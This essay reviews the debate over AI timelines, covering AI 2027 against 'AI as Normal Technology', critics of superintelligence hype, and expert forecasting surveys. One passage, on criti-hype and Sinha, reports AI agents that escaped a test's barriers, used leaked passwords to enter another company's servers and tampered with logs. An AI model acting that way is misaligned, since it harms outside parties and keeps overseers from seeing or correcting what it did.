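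The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, not by most doctors or lawyers. AI companies face little regulation and use their own models immediately. *AI 2027* argues that if these companies reached superintelligence, they could use it to remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. *Lab vs. Life* suggests a less dramatic version, in which companies no longer have to reorganise jobs around a new technology because AI adapts itself to the job. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI could plan how to reorganise the workplace around it, write the software and teach the staff.

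Competition might shorten the delays too. New companies might ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, and force more careful rivals to follow. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* (2025) describes a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In Lifland's scenario, the United States and China each try to stay ahead by setting up special economic zones free of some of the usual restrictions.

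Narayanan and Kapoor answer that competition can also waste the gains from AI. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more and longer briefs, neither is better off and the judge has more to read. This is a good reason to expect less benefit from AI, but it doesn't show that lawyers will be slow to use it.

The two groups also draw different lessons from self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project argues that AI took decades to learn to drive because it learns inefficiently, which may improve, since teenagers learn in a few months. That is right about learning, but cars also have to be tested. Serious crashes are rare, so a company needs millions of miles of driving to show that its cars have fewer of them, however quickly the software learned. The futurists' reply is therefore more convincing for computer work that people can easily check than for work where a mistake could kill someone.

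### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025 members of both groups met for a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and found none. That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, but would stop being one if developers built and released "strong AGI" within the next decade. By this they meant systems that learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and at lower cost.

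Their dispute is therefore mostly about whether such systems are near. Narayanan and Kapoor think no company can produce them in a laboratory, because the systems would have to learn from long experience in the world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI.

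All of them thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They also expected that AI would not be discovering new science independently in early 2029. That now looks too cautious, at least in mathematics, because an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous geometry conjecture in May 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecasters have also moved away from these shared views. In November 2026 they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

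### Adoption and jobs in 2026

AI has quickly gained hundreds of millions of users. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion across its products in September 2026. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against a popular chart of ChatGPT's first two months, which they thought mainly reflected curiosity. They noted that the number of users had apparently only doubled in the following year, but that slowdown did not predict the later growth.

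The sceptics' better point is that "deployment is not diffusion": releasing a technology does not mean people will use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. But what happened next complicates their case. OpenAI released GPT-5 with software that turned on thinking automatically, and use of these models rose dramatically without users changing their habits.

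The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real, paid freelance projects (Mazeika et al., 2025). A system's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best system scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of its earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

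This sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is hard to dismiss as exam technique, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the bar exam. The score still measures what a product can do, not whether anyone has bought it. Because more than half the projects fail, a customer would also have to check every one, which takes time and some expertise. But freelance projects come with written instructions and a clear end, so a customer could hand them to AI without reorganising anything. If the score keeps rising, the freelance market will be an early and fairly clean test of how long the other stages take.

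AI's effects on the wider job market are still small. HRD America reported that US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and employers had cut a net 6,000 jobs. Fortune reported in December that, by Goldman Sachs's count, companies had blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 150 million jobs. Goldman also estimated that building data centres had raised construction employment to 319,000 above its trend.

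Low unemployment fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it is weak evidence against *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* also predicts that people will switch from one task to another until strong AGI arrives, so both views predict about the same unemployment figures for now.

Any effect of AI on employment might appear earlier among young workers, because employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no visible drop in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence of an effect, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. AI may well be reducing opportunities for beginners in some professions,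 but a general weakness in hiring could explain part of the pattern.

Scientific research is a clear example of a bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. Yet about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. AI had helped them produce ideas faster than they could test them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. The scientists had nevertheless adopted AI within a few years.

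### "Unless and until"

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor gave little space to recursive self-improvement. They thought it would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. In a footnote they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

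Narayanan has since given that concession more prominence. In his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He told the audience, "We're not AI skeptics", and urged them to build skills that complement AI. People who expect AI to replace them, he said, are trying to get rich before their skills lose their value.

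Narayanan's argument is much stronger as a case against a shock within weeks than as a case for a transition over decades. He is right that a superhuman AI researcher would not "suddenly" start treating patients or arguing in court. But if it led to machines that took over most office work within five years, the change would still be several times faster than electrification, even though it would not be sudden in his sense.

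*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, which will study the prospects of recursive self-improvement as well as the pace of adoption. The founders still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's abilities do, but they now say that adapting will take "dramatic institutional change". Narayanan and Kapoor plan to publish a book on the framework in 2027.

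Dan Williams thinks the futurists are right about AI's direction but doubts their claims about speed and scale. He calls his own position and Narayanan's "responsible AI scepticism". One reason for his doubt is that extreme predictions rarely come true. He thinks people should demand very good evidence before they expect the largest and fastest change in history within a few years.

But Williams considers none of the sceptical arguments decisive, and even Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the futurists that machines could eventually do most mental work. The disagreement about speed still matters a great deal in practice, because a change that takes forty years leaves time to retrain workers and rewrite laws, while four years is too short. Williams argues that because the responsible sceptics cannot rule out the faster change, societies should give that possibility a lot of weight in their decisions.

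## The critics' case that talk of superintelligence serves commercial interests

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the futurists by forecasting slower progress. Other critics ask who gains when people believe the futurists' forecasts. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who think the term AGI helps executives escape accountability, take up this question in *The AI Con* (2025), a book for general readers. It opens with a meeting in Washington in late 2023, at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked researchers, executives and civil rights groups for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think such numbers are fantasy. They call p(doom) a "ruse" that keeps people in awe of the industry and too distracted to see the harm its products do every day.

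Critics claim that forecasts of superintelligence attract money, draw attention away from present harms, and make one future look inevitable. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### Money and sincerity

AI has been linked with fundraising since it was named. Sinha (2026) recounts in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that the computer scientist John McCarthy chose the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1955 grant application, largely to set his project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from their book, Bender and Hanna write that McCarthy's generation won Cold War military funding with huge claims and little evidence. They think today's companies use the same methods on investors. In the second quarter of 2024, venture capital firms put $27.1 billion into AI and machine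 learning, nearly half of their total investment.

Investors plainly pay for promises, but some promises prove sound. In December 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students secretly auctioned their company, which had no product, only a paper about their success with neural networks. Google bought it for $44 million. Bender and Hanna tell this story to show how money and hype launched the current era of AI. But the paper described the image-recognition network that set off the AI boom, and in hindsight Google got a bargain. Some critics, such as the writer Ed Zitron, expect the present boom to end in a crash, but investors can overpay for a technology that works, as they did with the internet in the 1990s.

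The word "con" also implies deceit. Bender and Hanna allow that some of the sellers seem to believe their own marketing, but think their ability to sell it matters more. Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, puts much more weight on belief. Discussing his book *More Everything Forever* with Hendrix (2025) in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he called the technology billionaires "true believers". He thinks their creed makes their own interests look the same as humanity's and promises to free them from every limit, including death. Karen Hao, a journalist who gained unusual access to OpenAI for her book *Empire of AI* (2025), describes the pursuit of AGI as "quasi-religious". She says in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that she could not work out whether Sam Altman believes in it or merely finds the belief useful.

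Becker's version is more plausible, since people seldom need to lie about a belief they profit from. But a sincere believer may have good reasons as well as convenient ones, so the critic has to examine them. Becker examines some. He calculates that if energy use keeps growing by 3 percent a year, people will need all the energy on Earth in a couple of hundred years, the whole output of the sun about a thousand years later, and all the energy in the observable universe a few thousand years after that. Growth therefore has to end, which rules out the "forever" in his title. But the calculation allows for centuries of growth and has no bearing on whether AI will surpass people in the 2030s.

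Becker is more persuasive about climate change. Altman has suggested building a superintelligence and asking it for what the world needs to solve the problem, which Becker compares to asking for three wishes. Becker replies that people already have most of the technology they need but lack political agreement. He thinks a superintelligence could overcome that lack of agreement only by taking over the world.

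Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's work on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the creed to seven overlapping movements. Their 2024 paper groups these under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want technology to carry people beyond their biological limits, and longtermists give great moral weight to the vast number of people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas in turn to twentieth-century eugenics. Fisher and Severini summarise their charge as being that the movements form a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism.

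That history is a reason to examine what AGI's promoters value, but it cannot show whether anyone can build AGI. Gebru and Torres have a better argument, about safety, that does not depend on the motives of the people building AGI. Engineers can test a bridge against the loads it will carry because they know what the bridge is for. Nobody can list everything that a system meant for any task might do, so nobody can test it in the same way.

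### Forecasts that change what happens

Sociologists have studied technological promises for decades without assuming that anyone is lying. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, suggest studying how people use forecasts in the present to raise money, coordinate their work and manage uncertainty, instead of trying to predict the future.

A forecast can make a technology more likely to arrive, even if the forecaster had no good grounds for it. If a respected laboratory announces that a technology is ten years away, investors fund it, students train for it, and rivals start their own projects so as not to fall behind. The standard example is Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chip makers came to treat it as a schedule because each expected its competitors to keep to it. Part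 of the steady growth that Kurzweil presents as a law of history therefore came from companies planning to meet that schedule.

Many other promises have failed. Brown and Michael, who studied xenotransplantation (the transplanting of animal organs into people), write that "the past is littered with failed futures." Supporters of xenotransplantation had presented it as a convenient supply of organs. But animals differ enough from people that the human body may reject their organs, and they are similar enough that their diseases might spread to patients. Investment can pay for research on such problems, but it cannot guarantee a solution.

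James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, that the forecast of AGI is fulfilling itself by drawing in resources. He says researchers who might have worked on other kinds of AI join companies that scale up language models, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own industries.

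If talk of AGI attracts hundreds of billions of dollars and many of the best researchers, AGI should arrive sooner than it otherwise would, provided it is possible at all. Critics therefore have less reason to assume that the forecast is wrong as the hype raises more money.

### "Deep hype"

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, offers the most developed theory of how such promises last. Deep hype is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. It is almost impossible to check now, so attention and investment can continue for years, whereas ordinary hype is short-lived because the product soon arrives and people can judge it. He calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", something imagined that people take for fact because it comes with the authority of science.

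His evidence is public statements and documents from AGI's leading promoters, which he sorts by nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern the technology: what AGI means, what it would do, when it would come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. He thinks promoters benefit from each. For example, a vague definition lets them keep promising AGI, and a predicted date can be near enough to justify spending but too distant for anyone to hold them to account. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, then a record for a private technology company, although researchers did not agree on what AGI was. Altman also co-founded Worldcoin, which is marketed as a system of identity and finance for the age of AI, so he is offering a remedy for a problem that OpenAI is helping to create.

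Belsunces Gonçalves describes his paper as theoretical. He interprets statements that he selected, and does not measure whether forecasts get bolder before funding rounds or whether investors act on them. Some of his examples are also easier to check than his theory implies, because they name a specific year. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was an even chance of AGI by 2028, and Amodei's forecast named 2026.

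Belsunces Gonçalves's argument about definitions is stronger. Becker told Hendrix in April 2025 that the companies would "definitely say that it's here" whether or not AGI had arrived, and in September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia both said AGI had arrived without defining it. But Belsunces Gonçalves also treats AGI as technically infeasible, which is the point in dispute. If AGI is feasible, much of what he calls fiction is an early description of it. His complaint that the promises often bring no "tangible progress" is also less convincing now that AI has proved famous theorems this year.

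### Do warnings distract from present harms?

The harms the critics have in mind are well documented, and none of them requires a superintelligence. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because a facial recognition program had matched his driving licence to a video of someone else committing a theft. Three years later, as Bender and Hanna also recount, police in the city made a similar error and held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the video was visibly not pregnant. Scientific American's interview with Hao describes workers in Kenya who suffered psychological trauma after having to read some of the worst material on the internet so that OpenAI could build a filter against it. O'Sullivan adds the example of warehouse workers whose handheld devices dictate their movements.

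Bender and Hanna had already argued in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (*Scientific American*, 2023) that talk of extinction distracts from such cases. *Nature*'s editors argued similarly that year, telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) notes this in its reply to them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, a second saw five about its immediate harms, a third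 saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI, including how likely they were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was at the edge of statistical significance. The effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test on the larger third sample. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

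This is good evidence that people can worry about two things at once. But five headlines may not show the effect of years of news coverage, and the critics are at least as concerned about governments and funders, who have limited time and money. O'Sullivan cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which placed its strictest duties on the most powerful models, and a British taskforce devoted to extreme risks. The British example supports him, but the American one is weaker because President Trump had revoked the order almost a year before the essay appeared. O'Sullivan also concedes that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms too. To show that warnings distract governments, someone would have to compare budgets and legislation before and after the warnings became prominent.

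Warnings of extinction may hold less of the public's attention than the critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not led to lasting public action. Concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### One future among several

The critics' best argument concerns the claim that AGI is inevitable. Hao distinguishes two factions in the industry, "boomers" who expect AGI to bring utopia and "doomers" who expect it to destroy humanity. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, she says both think AGI is coming soon and conclude that they must be the ones to control it. In Tech Policy Press' *Decolonizing the Future*, she compares the companies to old empires, each of which justified its expansion by pointing to worse empires. Fisher and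 Severini likewise find that belief in AGI creates pressure to build it first.

Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and Sinha notes that Trump wants the term to replace "artificial intelligence". A week after the speech, an executive order required federal agencies to use it for AI of every kind, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, O'Sullivan writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." The industry's plans suggest he is right to object. Hao reports that Altman wants 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033, at a cost of around $10 trillion. OpenAI would then need about 45 times as much power as New York City, which uses about 5.5 gigawatts on average. It can't build these data centres without land, permits and power stations, which governments can refuse. Hao would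 put the effort into specialised systems such as AlphaFold, and O'Sullivan points to unions that have negotiated limits on the software that manages their members.

Many people who warn about superintelligence also deny that it is inevitable. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky thought a pause too weak and wrote in *Time* that people needed to "shut it all down", which makes sense only if development can be stopped. Belsunces Gonçalves mentions both appeals but still groups Yudkowsky and Hinton with "cyberlibertarians", who by his own definition reject democratic regulation of technology. Bender and Hanna declare in *Beyond the Hype* that "none of this is inevitable". Yudkowsky could agree, though he would give a very different reason for stopping.

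### Critics who spread the hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, warned in 2021 that critics can amplify the claims they attack. In what he called "criti-hype", critics accept a company's boast that its product will transform society but describe the transformation as a disaster. For example, he complained that critics of social media had accepted the companies' sales talk about how well they could steer people's behaviour. He borrowed the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones.

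Bender and Hanna would call warnings about superintelligence criti-hype, because they make the product sound godlike. But critics can also exaggerate the influence of the hype. O'Sullivan thinks superintelligence has "colonized our collective imagination", yet participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about the end of humanity, even after reading about that threat.

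Sinha tries to avoid the trap by removing the metaphors. Sinha argues that calling a language model's error a "hallucination" wrongly suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth, and objects in the same way to calling AI agents "rogue" after a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In plainer words, the agents got past the barriers around a test, used leaked passwords to enter another company's servers and tampered with the logs. This description is better, but it makes the incident no less alarming.

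### What a motive can prove

Many forecasts and warnings have come from people with nothing to sell. Decades before there was an AI industry to invest in, Turing and Good predicted that machines would surpass people. Hinton gave up his job, as did the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Such people may still want attention, and some of the groups that employ them depend on donors who fear AI, but these interests differ from those of a company seeking investors.

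A commercial motive is also too easy to find. O'Sullivan thinks company heads warn of extinction partly to keep regulation light. Fisher and Severini quote the opposite accusation from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes regulation, that some chief executives who warn of danger want rules that would protect them from new competitors. Both accounts are plausible, and someone who already distrusts the executives can pick either.

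The critics do establish that statements from AI companies are weak evidence. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AGI is near, and a chief executive who needs funding announces that it is. If he would certainly say so when it was true, and would be 80 percent likely to say so when it was false, his announcement should raise the investor's estimate only to about 35 percent. If the announcement came instead from a researcher who would make it 80 percent of the time when it was true and 20 percent of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise from 30 to about 63 percent.

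Ignoring the chief executive would leave the estimate at its original 30 percent rather than lower it to zero. He would have the same reason to promise AGI whether it was three years away or thirty, so his motive is no evidence of when it will arrive.

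## What surveys of experts show

Surveys of large numbers of AI researchers may be better evidence about AGI than the statements of company heads, because most researchers don't need to impress investors. Pollsters have run such surveys since the early 1970s, and both futurists and sceptics cite the results.

Futurists have often cited a poll that Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 the two philosophers wrote to about 550 people and received 170 answers. They avoided the term AGI and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked by what year the chance of such a machine would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, assuming no disaster interrupted science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. They also asked how likely it was that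 machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of the creation of such a machine.

| Group | Answered | Year of even odds | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% |
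| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |

People at the AGI conferences supplied 42 percent of the answers, and they presumably think AGI is worth building. Their answers pulled the overall median down to 2040, while the other groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. The mix of respondents matters much more for superintelligence. The conference attendees thought it nearly certain to follow within 30 years, while the most cited authors thought it as likely as not.

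Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, refused to answer the questionnaire, calling it "biased" and "a waste of time". If many others who thought the question foolish also did not reply, the poll would make experts look more enthusiastic about AI than they are. To check for this, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who had not replied, but only three answered. Their dates were not consistently later than everyone else's, though three answers are too few to offer much reassurance.

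An earlier poll, taken at Dartmouth College's 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, had very different results. When 123 attendees were asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent chose "never". The difference in wording could explain much of the gap, because "every aspect" may include emotion or consciousness, which "most human professions" does not.

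### Etzioni's rival poll

Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, founded by Paul Allen, who had argued for the "complexity brake". He thought Müller and Bostrom had surveyed too many of the wrong people. In 2016 he asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title given for long and important contributions to the field, a single question: when would superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, arrive? Of the 80 who answered, none said within ten years, 7.5 percent said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never.

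Etzioni combined the last two figures and wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5 percent of these experts considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The headline said that experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, replied in the same magazine. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but had drawn a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, though he was one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence.

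The two polls also conflict less than either side suggested. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, with superintelligence later still. Anyone who held that view in 2016 would have had to choose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, since the cutoff was 2041. That option covered both a researcher who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 2500. Dubhashi's review in Communications of the ACM nevertheless contrasts Müller and Bostrom's poll with later ones of "a more informed group" that reached very different conclusions. The main difference was in how people described the answers, as futurists say a machine that is probably 35 years away is coming within a lifetime, while sceptics say it is beyond the horizon.

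The surveys still differ in one respect, the share of experts who answered "never". A quarter of the fellows Etzioni surveyed said superintelligence would never be achieved, whereas only 4 percent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said the chance of human-level AI would never reach one half. Superintelligence is a higher bar, which may explain some of the gap, but the fellows may also have been more sceptical.

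### Two questions, 69 years apart

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, tried to avoid the dispute over samples by inviting people based on their publications. In 2016 they invited everyone who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and about a fifth replied. They repeated the survey in 2022. For the third round, described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they invited authors from six conferences and journals and offered to pay them, and about 15 percent replied.

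The researchers asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply. The table gives the year in which each combined forecast reaches a 50 percent probability.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
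|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 the researchers surveyed put it 69 years later.

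Slow adoption of machines that can already do a job should not explain this, because the survey told people to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues nevertheless attribute the later date to slow adoption, describing it as requiring economic deployment. One chapter of the report also credits Grace with Müller and Bostrom's milder wording, "most human professions". Newspaper reports of what "AI experts expect" will probably mix up the questions too, since even this careful review did.

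The order of the questions may account for part of the gap. People in the occupations group first considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract.

Two other answers are just as hard to reconcile. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the 2023 survey implied about a one in four chance that machines would beat people at every task by the early 2030s. Yet the median researcher gave only a 5 percent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and that job matters most for recursive self-improvement. Futurists can therefore cite the first figure and sceptics the second.

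Even for a single definition, the forecast date depends on how the question is asked. The survey asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, and others how likely the event was within a given number of years. The second form tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes, with the definition held constant, shift the date by ten to fifteen years.

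The results also depend on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each person gave only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine thousands of curves. Grace and her colleagues averaged the probabilities. Suppose three researchers put the chance of success by some year at 90, 40 and 35 percent. The average is 55 percent, so the combined forecast is above even odds, although two of the three think success by then is less likely than not.

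For these reasons, changes between surveys are more informative than any one date. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for tasks hardly moved and the date for occupations moved 26 years later, even though language models had improved enormously. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the two dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier. The researchers apparently changed their minds after seeing what the new systems could do, rather than by extrapolating from the systems of 2020 or 2021.

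*2022 AI expert survey results* reports that the median researcher gave an argument for an intelligence explosion an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. The median researcher also thought it 60 percent likely that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of being able to do every task.

### Scaling and the AAAI panel

In March 2025 a panel convened by the AAAI's president published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Sceptics have since cited this figure as evidence that AGI is far away.

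The question did not mention a date. Yann LeCun, for example, could have ticked "very unlikely" and still expected a different design to succeed within a decade or so. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. A few months before the report appeared, OpenAI had begun to release its "thinking" models, which it trained partly by trial and error. One respondent could count that as more scaling and another as a new idea. The result is good evidence that most of these researchers thought something was missing in early 2025, and it counts against the claim that experts endorse scaling alone. It has little bearing on how soon developers will find what is missing.

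### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has surveyed the same panel repeatedly since the summer of 2025, so changes in the results are less likely to come from a change in who replied. The panel includes experts, among them computer scientists, economists and technologists, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in tournaments, usually about world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the founding paper by Connacher Murphy and colleagues, reports that most of the experts' forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying.

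The institute asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in its eighth wave. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a system on sale to the public that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
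- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, both on the assumption that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The institute had first asked how likely this was, and the median answer in both groups was 80 percent. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these by 80 percent gives overall chances of about 20, 40 and 60 percent, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. The multiplication is only approximate because the medians come from separate answers.

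Panelists were also predicting other panelists' opinions, and this kind of question has already led to a misreported result. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and developing new cures for cancer. A reader objected that the question had asked what share of panelists would pick "rapid" as the best description in 2030, and the institute corrected its summary. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

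Over the panel's first nine months, its members came to expect larger effects from AI. The institute asks them how AI in 2040 will compare with past technologies, on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are small given how rapidly AI improved over those months.

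A question about the near term shows how quickly such forecasts can become outdated. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The best figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Many of the people who made the forecast for 2050 were therefore working from an outdated picture of the present, though this does not refute their forecast. The ninth wave, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about the dangers of AI instead of the pace of progress.

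### Researchers' views in late 2026

In the most recent survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. In 2025, by contrast, 70 percent of the AAAI's respondents opposed halting research on AGI until people could fully control it. The samples and questions differ, and slowing is a much weaker measure than halting, so the two results don't show that researchers changed their minds. The newer survey is still the better guide to what researchers think now, because it reflects a year of discoveries that the older surveys could not take into account. People rarely want to slow a technology they believe has stalled, though some may want to because of its present harms.

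In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing it. The petition doesn't measure how common this concern is among employees, because it leaves out everyone who declined to sign. But it shows that many of them take seriously a prospect that the median researcher in 2023 thought only 5 percent likely by 2033.

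Some professional forecasters have brought their dates forward even further since the panel's spring survey. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that in November the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. No large survey has asked researchers for their dates since AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, so every median quoted here probably lags behind current opinion.

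### Who counts as an expert

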